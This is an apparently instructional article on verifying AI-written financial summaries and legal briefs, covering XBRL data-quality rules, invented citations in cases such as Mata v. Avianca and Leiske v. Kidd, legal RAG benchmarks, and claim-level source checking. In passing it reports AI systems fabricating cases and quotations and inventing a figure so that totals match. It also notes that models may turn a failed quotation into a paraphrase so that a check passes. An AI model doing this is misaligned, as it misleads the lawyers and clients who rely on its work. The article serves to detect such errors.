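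The arithmetic behind these false alarms was usually correct. In Cisco's case, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was assets that the shortened statements left out. The checklist probably contributed to this mistake by presenting simplified sums as complete.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without a false alarm, but the way the test created errors made some of them easier to spot. Altering a figure by a percentage can produce a value like $534.66 million in a table of whole millions, which looks odd even without checking the sums. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 79%.

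A fixed program that tested 15 relationships raised no false alarms, because Panda chose relationships that held in all the clean statements. It caught 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. A version with 30 relationships caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Testing more relationships helps only if the program has data on which items belong to each total, which a complete XBRL filing supplies.

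People also miss many such errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. In one document, the text gives passenger growth as 10.9% while the table shows 5.7%. Human reviewers found 44% of the errors that required this kind of reasoning, and 85% of their reports were right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 57%, but only 28% of its reports were right. An automatic comparison of text and table could catch errors that a human editor would miss.

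### Public rules for testing filings

The comparison with XBRL assumes that the company tagged its figures correctly. XBRL US, the American branch of the organisation behind the format, publishes free rules for testing this. By version 30, in June 2026, its Data Quality Committee had approved 196 of them. Like the insurance rules discussed earlier, many can be written as constraints:

| Rule | What it tests |
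|---|---|
| 0004 | Assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity |
| 0015 | Items that should never be negative are not negative |
| 0084 | Figures for shorter periods add up to the figure for the longer one |
| 0095 | Two figures for shares outstanding do not differ by a factor of more than 100 |
| 0126 | The items in a financial statement add up to the reported totals |
| 0146 | The income statement in an annual report covers a year |
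| 0192 | Amounts on the balance sheet have the right scale |

A firm can run these rules on the filing before comparing the summary with it. Passing them doesn't prove the accounts are true, because false figures can still add up correctly. *LAVA* (2026), which covers the auditing of financial documents, describes an example in which an AI system invented a figure so that the items matched the stated total.

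An international contest in 2026 used three of the rules, 0015, 0117 and 0126, to create 680 test cases. Entrants had to find the value a company reported and work out the value implied by its other data. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes an entry that used fixed rules and no language model. It processed all the cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.3% of them right, compared with 97.8% for the winners.

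The contest misleadingly counted a wrong implied value as a calculation error. At least 23 of the 25 calculation errors by the two joint winners were on cases under rule 0015. In every published example for this rule, the right answer was the reported value with its sign reversed, so there was nothing to calculate. As in the tests of language models, choosing the right figure or method was harder than the arithmetic.

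### True figures that mislead

Suppose the model writes this about the retailer: "Revenue rose a strong 12.4% to $2,061 million in 2025, and the company expects further growth in 2026." Every figure passes, but the sentence could still mislead an investor in four ways.

The choice of base year may make the retailer's performance look better than it is. If revenue was $2,140 million in 2023, it is still 3.7% below that level two years later. The firm could require a longer comparison, such as five years of revenue, which the check could compute from older filings.

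The summary may also omit a loss. If the retailer lost $95 million in 2025, the filing contains a tag for the loss, but a check that covers only the figures in the summary will miss the omission. Checking the summary against a list of required measures, such as net income and operating cash flow, would catch it. The list won't catch the omission of an unusual but important item, such as a lawsuit described in the notes.

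No tag corresponds to the word "strong". Growth of 12.4% may be weak if competitors grew by 20%. An editor can delete "strong" or replace it with a comparison the firm can check.

The forecast cannot be checked against a reported figure, because 2026 is not over. A source check can confirm that the company made the forecast and that the summary kept its conditions, such as "if interest rates fall". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error that a model judge checks for in summaries of financial text, including dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation. An analyst still has to judge whether the forecast is reasonable.

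A US broker has to deal with all four problems, because its messages to the public must be fair and balanced as well as accurate. Some evidence suggests that language models make selective emphasis more common. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that AI-written news summaries often framed events through emphasis and omission more than human-written ones did, though it did not study company results.

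One way to look for such effects is to compare the decisions readers make. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) describes a study in which four models summarised management's discussion of results at the 100 largest US listed companies. Gemini then recommended buying, holding or selling each share, once from the summary and once from the full text. When Gemini ran again on the same full text, it changed its recommendation in about 11% of cases, so a firm that copies this test should measure that variation before attributing a changed recommendation to the summary.

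## Citations in court filings

Like a tagged figure in a company's accounts, a citation in a court filing points to one place in a public record, so a program can do part of the checking. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" stands for page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and for a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. But lawyers cite a decision to support an argument, and a decision can be exactly where the citation puts it and have nothing to do with that argument. A full check answers four questions:

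| Question | Method | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation in a database of decisions | The case is real but irrelevant |
| Is the quotation exact? | Compare it with the text of the decision | The words are real but come from a dissenting judge |
| Does the case support the point? | Read the decision | A higher court later overturned it |
| Is it still good law? | Look it up in a citator, a record of how later decisions treated it | The lawyer misread the case |

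The last question serves the same purpose as checking the date on the invented lender's brochure. After a higher court overturns a decision, the decision still supports the sentence that cites it, but that sentence no longer describes the law.

### Varghese v. China Southern Airlines

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339. In his sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel examined *Varghese* in enough detail that all four questions can be applied to it.

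The *Varghese* citation fails the first check because page 1339 of the cited volume falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court. The docket number on the supposed decision also belonged to another case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party called Varghese in electronic records going back to 2010.

Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had run this check and couldn't find the full decision. But he did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case, and thought the decisions Avianca couldn't find might be unpublished or hard to access. It is unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only before filing supposed copies of the decisions in April. Either way, he filed something after the search had failed, and a lookup protects a firm only if a failed search stops the filing.

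The quotation check depends on where the opinion's text comes from. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Any quotation copied from those excerpts would match them word for word. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, describes a firm that, after its own AI errors, now requires a PDF of the opinion behind every quotation. The rule is a good one if the PDF must come from a court or a legal database.

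On the third question, *Varghese* looks like a strong citation at first because it discusses whether a bankruptcy can pause the deadline for suing an airline, which is what Mata's lawyers needed. A model judge that received only the brief and the excerpt might well have approved it. A careful reader would have had doubts. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and the case begins as Susan Varghese's claim over George Varghese's death, turns into Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

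A citator has no record of an invented case, so a lawyer who looked there only for warnings that the case had been overturned would have found none. Three of the four checks can therefore pass a case that doesn't exist, which is why the lookup has to come first.

### What a lookup can and cannot tell

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Hicks explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that the site's Citation Lookup page takes one citation at a time and opens the case found at that citation. To check a whole brief, a developer can send the text to a programming interface, which matches each citation against more than 18 million in the database and flags the ones it can't find.

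A match shows that some case has that citation, but it may not be the case in the brief. *Varghese* cited a decision called *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* at 738 F.2d 1153. That decision doesn't exist, but the citation belongs to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. A program that flagged only missing citations would probably miss *Holliday*, so it should also compare the names, the court and the year. Searching by name alone is no safer. *Varghese* also cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as an Eleventh Circuit decision from 2008. A case of that name exists, but the Supreme Court decided it in 1996 and didn't discuss bankruptcy.

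A citation that a database search fails to find may still be genuine. The lawyer may have mistyped a digit, or a free database may lack a decision that commercial services carry. Two of the invented decisions in *Mata* had numbers in the style of Westlaw, a commercial service, so a lawyer could easily have explained away a failed search in a free database. A citation that is not found should therefore go to a person, who should find the decision elsewhere or delete the citation.

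Programs can also compare quotations with the decisions they come from, but lawyers often shorten what they quote. Suppose an opinion contains the sentence "The bankruptcy stay does not pause the deadline," and a brief quotes it as "The bankruptcy stay ... pause[s] the deadline." A strict comparison would reject this quotation, but it would also reject every legitimate use of dots and brackets. A looser comparison of the text on either side of the dots would accept it, even though omitting "does not" reverses the meaning. The program could instead show a person the full sentence whenever a quotation leaves something out.

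A program can catch an invented quotation without having the cited decision by searching a whole database for the quoted words, but it should not count every match as confirmation. If the database includes briefs as well as decisions, the only match may be the brief that contains the invented quotation. Real court orders also repeat invented citations to condemn them, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases represent these citations.

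Some AI assistants can search CourtListener while they write. This should make invented cases rarer, but legal research tools that search real databases still make errors. Hicks says a lookup cannot show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and that checking this "still takes a careful read".

A citator shows what happened to a decision after it was issued, which a reader can't learn from the decision itself. According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The best-known citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to create.

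A warning in a citator applies to the whole decision, which may have settled several issues. If a higher court reversed only the part about damages, a lawyer may still be able to cite the part about deadlines. A missing warning is harder to spot, because a later decision can undermine an earlier one without mentioning it.

The models in Harvey's test also dropped strong arguments from earlier filings and conceded points the client didn't need to concede. A brief with either fault can pass all four checks on every citation, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice the fault.

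### More than 2,000 detected cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Hicks reported in November that more than 800 of the decisions involved licensed lawyers and most of the rest involved people who represented themselves.

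The database grew by about five entries a day between May and October. Some of that growth may come from better searching, since Charlotin describes the database as a work in progress and also adds older decisions. The total is still alarming, but it doesn't measure how often filings contain errors.

An invented citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. This generally excludes citations that only an opponent has challenged and citations that the lawyer withdrew before the judge reacted.

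Opposing lawyers do not always check each other's citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota case, the plaintiff's lawyer had not checked the citations in the defendant's brief. He told the court he hadn't thought it necessary because he believed he had the winning argument. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge noticed false citations in a company's motion and waited to see whether the other side would use any too. It did not, but it flagged only one invented quotation in the company's motion.

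Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many filings contain citations from a language model, and nobody does. The count of errors is imprecise too, because each decision is one entry whether the filing contained one wrong quotation or dozens. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

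The database can't show whether lawyers make these errors less often than people who represent themselves. Lawyers account for about 40% of the entries, but they may file far more briefs, and judges may read the filings of unrepresented people with more suspicion.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings and ask the four questions about every citation in it. If they found no invented case among 300 independent citations, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%. Citations in the same brief may not be independent, since they may all come from one chatbot, so the sample would have to cover many briefs. Checking that the cases exist would be quick. Finding out how often real cases fail to support the argument would take many hours of reading, and courts probably detect this error least often.

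### The correction in Leiske v. Kidd

In January 2026, Richards, Layton & Finger, a large Delaware law firm, filed a brief with invented quotations in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The firm had a written AI policy at the time. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described what happened next in her July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*

Five days after the filing, the opposing lawyers told the court about the errors. The next day, Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and that nobody had properly verified the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the sentences in place. When the opposing lawyers objected again, he replied that the authorities were real and supported his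 arguments, and complained that they had gone to the court without talking to him first.

One of these authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that people who run a company almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

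Between them, three of the four checks would have caught the errors that Will described:

| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| A citation to a case that does not exist | Database lookup |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Comparison with the text of the decision |
| The same sentence without quotation marks | Reading the decision |
| *Perconti* as authority for a principle it does not contain | Reading the decision |

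The brief may not have contained an error of the first kind. Will's order refers to fictitious and non-existent citations but gives no example of an invented case, and *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the cases as real. If they are real, every citation would have passed a lookup. A citator would probably have found no problems either, since the order mentions no overturned decisions.

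The correction made the brief harder to check. A program could have found the invented sentences in seconds while they were still in quotation marks. Once the marks were removed, the sentences read as ordinary descriptions of the law, and only someone who read the decisions could tell that they were wrong. A firm that sends a draft back to a language model because a quotation failed should expect the same result, because turning a quotation into a paraphrase is the easiest way to pass the check. The firm should treat any sentence that has lost its quotation marks as a new claim and have someone read the case.

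Brinsa gives further details from Will's final opinion of November 13. Rollo chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI. He drafted and shortened arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool the firm was testing under his lead and had not cleared for general use. The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

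Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Under Delaware's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and she accepted that the firm's safeguards met that standard. The policy and training protected the firm from a sanction but did not keep the errors out of the brief. The firm's policy was to review AI output, but it apparently had no step that would stop a filing if nobody had done so.

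In July, Will ordered Rollo to explain who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, which tools they used for verification, whether any lawyer had read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. A firm that records its citation checks could answer most of these questions from the log. The last question concerns a common weakness in checking, since any edit made after the check can bring an error back. Lookups and quotation comparisons are quick enough to run again on the final document just before filing.

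A firm's ban on AI cannot protect it from AI-generated errors in text written elsewhere. In a patent case between Lexos and Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. One of them had used ChatGPT, though he said that people had written 95% of the brief. Three others worked at a different firm, which had a strict policy against AI in court filings, according to Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*. They said they had not known about the ChatGPT research. Checking every citation in the final document can catch such errors regardless of where the text came from.

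### What a signature certifies

Judges punished most of these errors under rules that are older than language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Delaware and Minnesota have largely copied, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata*, Castel held that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Will added that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

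Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adapted, to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, but the opinion is stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments, and failures to cite controlling authority. Checking for missing authority goes beyond the four questions, because a decision the draft omits has no citation to look up and the lawyer must find it through independent research. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts often follow the Association's interpretation of its rules.

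Florida has since written the duty into its court rules. Under Rule 2.515(d)(2), as the Supreme Court of Florida amended it in *In re* (2026), everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amendment took effect on June 15 and also covers people without a lawyer. If a court finds a violation, it must give the signer a chance to respond before it imposes sanctions, which include a reprimand, striking the document, payment of the other side's fees and dismissal of the case.

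The same rule has long required signers to represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause is stricter because it has no such qualification. A lawyer who sincerely believed *Varghese* was a real case would still have made a false representation, although the court could consider the lawyer's good faith when choosing a sanction.

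"Exist" clearly covers the first of the four questions. "Accurately cited" must cover the volume and page, and most naturally covers quotations too. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers *Perconti*, a real case that was cited correctly but described wrongly, and the rule doesn't define it. An overturned decision still exists and can be cited accurately, so the fourth question probably falls under the older requirement of good grounds. A firm that tested only for what the new clause plainly requires could automate nearly all of the work, but it would still miss the errors that remained in Rollo's correction.

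The court also barred Florida's lower courts from keeping their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify the accuracy of filings, which had varied by circuit. The new rule applies to a false citation whether a person or a model produced it. This is sensible, because a judge can learn from a disclosure how the lawyer wrote the brief, but not whether the cases are real. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* reports that, the day after the amendment, Judge Barksdale asked the federal judiciary to add the same wording to Rule 11.

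The fines so far have been small for a law firm. Mata's two lawyers and their firm together had to pay $5,000, and had to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief that she had drafted largely with AI and had not verified. There, as in *Mata* and *Leiske*, the lawyer's response made matters worse. The Fifth Circuit found that she had not been forthcoming when it asked for an explanation, and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if Mata's lawyers had admitted the problem after Avianca first questioned the cases. So when someone reports a false citation, a person who did not write the brief should check every citation in it against all four questions before anyone replies to the court.

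## Legal research tools and the sources they cite

Checking whether a case supports a sentence takes time, and legal research companies have tried to reduce that work by giving a language model the relevant cases before it writes. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal databases. In late 2023 both launched products that answer a lawyer's question in a few paragraphs, with links to sources. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

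### How a real source ends up beside a false sentence

The method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has two steps. First, a search program looks for stored passages related to the question, usually by turning texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picking the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Then a language model receives the question and these passages and writes the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam, because the model can read a fact such as the date of *Brown v. Board of Education* in a database instead of having to remember it.

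Both the search and the model's reading of the results can go wrong. The search finds texts that resemble the question, which may not be the ones that govern it. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. The search probably picked it because the plaintiff was called Luther. The model can also misread a relevant passage. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described a company's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property in the game Second Life. Westlaw's product reported the company's position as the court's own.

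A working link shows that the cited case exists, but not that it supports the point. A citator may also miss the problem. Lexis+ AI once gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The linked case was real and had not been overturned, and LexisNexis's citator showed a positive symbol beside it. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older decision that the Supreme Court had overruled.

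### The Stanford study of 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools, and GPT-4 without a database, on 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick the ones that produced errors.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Questions from bar exam preparation |
| Dependent on place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
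| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for support for the idea that a pedestrian who blocks sunlight from solar panels commits theft |

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, and one false statement was enough to make it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked its citations. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, but "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or lacks citations for its key statements. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, graded a sample of 48 answers and gave 85.4%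 of them the same overall grade.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. Almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong or badly sourced. It appears as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the third column only because it so rarely gave a complete answer.

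Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for a false statement. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long with the same density of errors, its rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%. Length could explain about half of the gap between the two tools.

The products fail in different ways, which affects how well an output check could catch their errors. In 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, the researchers found a reasoning error, often about a relevant source. A check that compares the answer with the source could catch many of these. For Lexis+ AI, the most common causes were a poor search (47%) and a source that did not apply (38%), such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction. The same check could miss an answer based on the wrong case, because the answer may match that case.

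Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case its citator flags. If so, this safeguard removed the clearest sign that the stated rule was wrong, much as Rollo's correction did by removing the quotation marks.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practice guides, was the wrong product for questions about case law. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes co-author Daniel Ho's reply that the researchers had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times without success.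 Thomson Reuters then gave them access. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90% on real research questions, with at least two lawyers grading the answers. It suggested that the researchers had asked types of questions that its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a random sample of what customers ask, which only the vendors know. They chose hard questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and to test the vendors' claim that RAG had solved the problem.

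Both figures could be right for the questions they cover. But hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions, which are fairly ordinary. Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asks 20 questions for a brief gets two wrong answers on average.

LexisNexis complained that the researchers had not contacted it and said its own analysis found far fewer hallucinations, but it also used the study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the product's lead over Ask Practical Law AI and explains that the company promises "not perfection", only that every linked citation is free of hallucinations. By that standard, Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would also be free of hallucinations. Dahn (2024), writing as Westlaw's head of product management in *How Harmful Are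 Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed the term "errors" instead, because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. That term would be clearer, and a firm buying such a tool should ask which errors the vendor's figure includes.

### Who builds the tests of 2026

The products have changed a lot since then. Thomson Reuters now sells Westlaw Brief Builder, in which AI agents research and draft a brief with a lawyer, according to Colbert (2026), who heads that part of the business. We can't apply the 2024 rates to this product.

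Several of the newer tests come from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and reached a valuation of $15.5 billion in September, as Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. The needless concessions, dropped arguments and set-aside decisions described earlier come from its Legal Agent Bench on US case law, which tested briefs written by AI. Harvey built the test from court decisions and federal filings that the Free Law Project collects, and in part of it the models could search CourtListener directly. The test shows that strong models still make these errors, but Hicks does not say how often each error occurred or whether the models with access to the database made fewer of them.

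Both organisations have a stake in the CourtListener database. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, which offers it as a remedy for AI errors. Harvey's research product draws on more than 9 million CourtListener opinions, according to Harvey's *US Case Law*. Harvey's *Release Notes* state that this collection has no unpublished opinions and may have limited coverage of some state courts, and refer customers to LexisNexis for the fullest coverage.

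The case-law test belongs to a larger benchmark. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe tasks in which an agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and has to produce finished work for review. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the contributors, so companies whose models take the test also helped with it. Other organisations have run it too:

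- Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a leaderboard that Mercor runs in partnership with Harvey, covers 1,749 public tasks. The best score is 27.4%.
- Vals AI ran its own version in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.0% and came 37th.
- Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) presents a run on 120 private tasks. Keeping them private makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but Harvey wrote these tasks as well.

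These scores are far lower than the 88.56% that Claude Fable 5 achieved on LegalBench, an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse, whereas in Harvey's benchmark the agent has to work out which documents matter. Harvey's scoring is also much stricter, because a task usually counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion on a list. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria would pass only about 21% of tasks. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Bench Law Firm Knowledge*, two strong models met about half of the criteria. A memo can also fail because it omits an issue, even if it contains no false statements.

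Toulme (2026), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, describes a set of case-law problems that Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI selected because leading models could not solve them, even with web search. Low scores on such a set result from how the problems were selected. Midpage, which sells case-law search and its own citator, runs a benchmark in which agents search Midpage's data.

The Stanford study measured how often Lexis and Westlaw answers cited sources that didn't support them, but none of these tests measures that rate for the current tools. A firm that needs the current rate has to collect its own questions and have lawyers grade the answers.

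### Checking an answer claim by claim

Grading by hand is slow, so many firms will want to automate at least part of it. An automatic source check usually works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
2. A search program finds the passages in the cited source that are most relevant to each claim.
3. A second model decides whether the passages support the claim.
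4. The firm's software approves the answer only if every claim passes, and otherwise returns it for revision or sends it to a person.

The first step, splitting the answer into claims, is harder than it looks. If a sentence in the answer reads "This does not apply to commercial leases", the splitter has to replace "this" with what it refers to. It also has to keep any conditions. If it shortens "landlords with more than five flats must register" to "landlords must register", the check tests a broader claim than the one in the answer.

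For the third step, a firm can use a trained classifier or a general model as a judge. MiniCheck, released in 2024, is a classifier that takes a text and a claim and returns the probability that the text supports the claim. To create training data, its developers had a language model write short documents in which several sentences together supported a claim, then removed one of those sentences. These examples trained the classifier not to treat a claim as supported just because the text contains most of its words. The largest of the original models has 770 million parameters, which is small enough to run on every sentence a firm produces. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a successor, has 7 billion parameters and can process much longer texts at once.

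FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that uses large general models as judges. Each judge receives the whole document, the request and the answer. One version of the instructions tells the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and to quote an excerpt as evidence. An ordinary program can then confirm that the excerpt is in the document. The benchmark also rejects answers that don't address the request, because an answer with almost no content is easy to support. Google released a second version of the benchmark in December 2025 as part of a wider set of tests.

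A model judge can handle longer arguments than a small classifier can, but it costs more and may give different verdicts on different runs. Magesh and colleagues chose not to use AI tools to grade the answers in their study because fidelity to legal authority matters too much. Harvey's benchmark uses model judges, but they check work against criteria that lawyers wrote, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether an answer is right.

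Checking an answer claim by claim also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If a checker correctly approves 95% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten true claims has a 60% chance of having them all approved.

### An exception two sections later

Take an invented housing law with these provisions:

- Section 12: "A landlord must return the deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends."
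- Section 13: "A landlord must give a receipt for the deposit."
- Section 14: "If the tenant disputes a deduction, the landlord may keep the disputed amount until the tribunal decides."

A tenant moved out 20 days ago. The landlord still has the whole $1,500 deposit and wants to deduct $400 for cleaning, which the tenant disputes. The tenant's lawyer asks a research tool what the landlord owes. Its answer is that a landlord must return the deposit within 14 days (citing section 12), so this landlord should already have returned the full $1,500.

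| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord must return the deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends | Section 12 | Supported |
| The tenancy ended 20 days ago | The lawyer's question | Supported |
| The landlord should already have returned the full $1,500 | Section 12 and the question | Supported |

The answer passes, but it is wrong. Under section 14 the landlord may keep $400 for now, so only $1,100 is overdue. If a lawyer demanded $1,500, the landlord would cite section 14 to dispute it.

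The checker correctly finds that section 12 supports the first claim. But the answer also depends on a false assumption, that no other provision changes the result. The splitter can't extract this assumption because the answer doesn't state it. And no single passage could support it, because showing that there is no exception requires searching the whole law.

The original MiniCheck could miss the exception even if it received all three sections. It cuts long documents into pieces, scores the claim against each piece and keeps the highest score. If sections 12 and 14 fell into different pieces and scored 0.97 and 0.05, the result would be 0.97. This method suits finding one supporting passage in a long document, but it gives no weight to pieces that contradict the claim. A judge that reads the whole law might notice section 14, but in Amazon's test the FACTS judge approved even more of the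 wrong answers than MiniCheck did.

Real answers contain the same error. In one answer the researchers received, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. The Missouri Supreme Court described the law that way in *Byrd*, but struck it down in the same opinion. A check against the descriptive passage would approve the claim, and a citator would not flag the citation, because *Byrd* itself is good law.

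In another of the study's examples, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people in the Fifth Circuit under a domestic violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun. The article it cited described the federal ban and, in the next sentence, the Fifth Circuit's ruling that the ban was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, after the researchers had graded the answer. The same answer would now be essentially right, so a stored verdict on a legal claim needs a date.

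A firm can improve the check by having the software add the missing claim, "No exception to this rule applies here", for each rule in an answer. The software could then search the rest of the law for references to the section and for words such as "unless", "except" and "subject to". Section 14 contains none of these, so a model would also have to read the neighbouring sections and look for anything that changes the result. This will turn up many exceptions that are irrelevant to the client, and a person will have to dismiss them. It also won't find an exception in a different law or a later court decision. When every claim has passed the source check, the lawyer can spend less time on the cited passages and more time reading parts of the law that the answer doesn't cite.

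## Removing doubtful claims with a statistical guarantee

A claim-by-claim source check usually holds back the whole answer if a single claim fails. A firm could instead delete the doubtful claims, meaning those that score below a threshold, and release the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the threshold so that at least a chosen share of the filtered answers, such as 90%, contain no false claim. They call the method conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that uses a model's past errors to give guarantees about its next prediction.

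### Choosing the threshold

The firm starts with a calibration set, a collection of questions with the model's answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring program gives each claim a number that should be higher for true claims. For the frequency score, one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scores, the model answers the same question five more times, and the program counts how many of the new answers support the claim. People then label every claim true or false.

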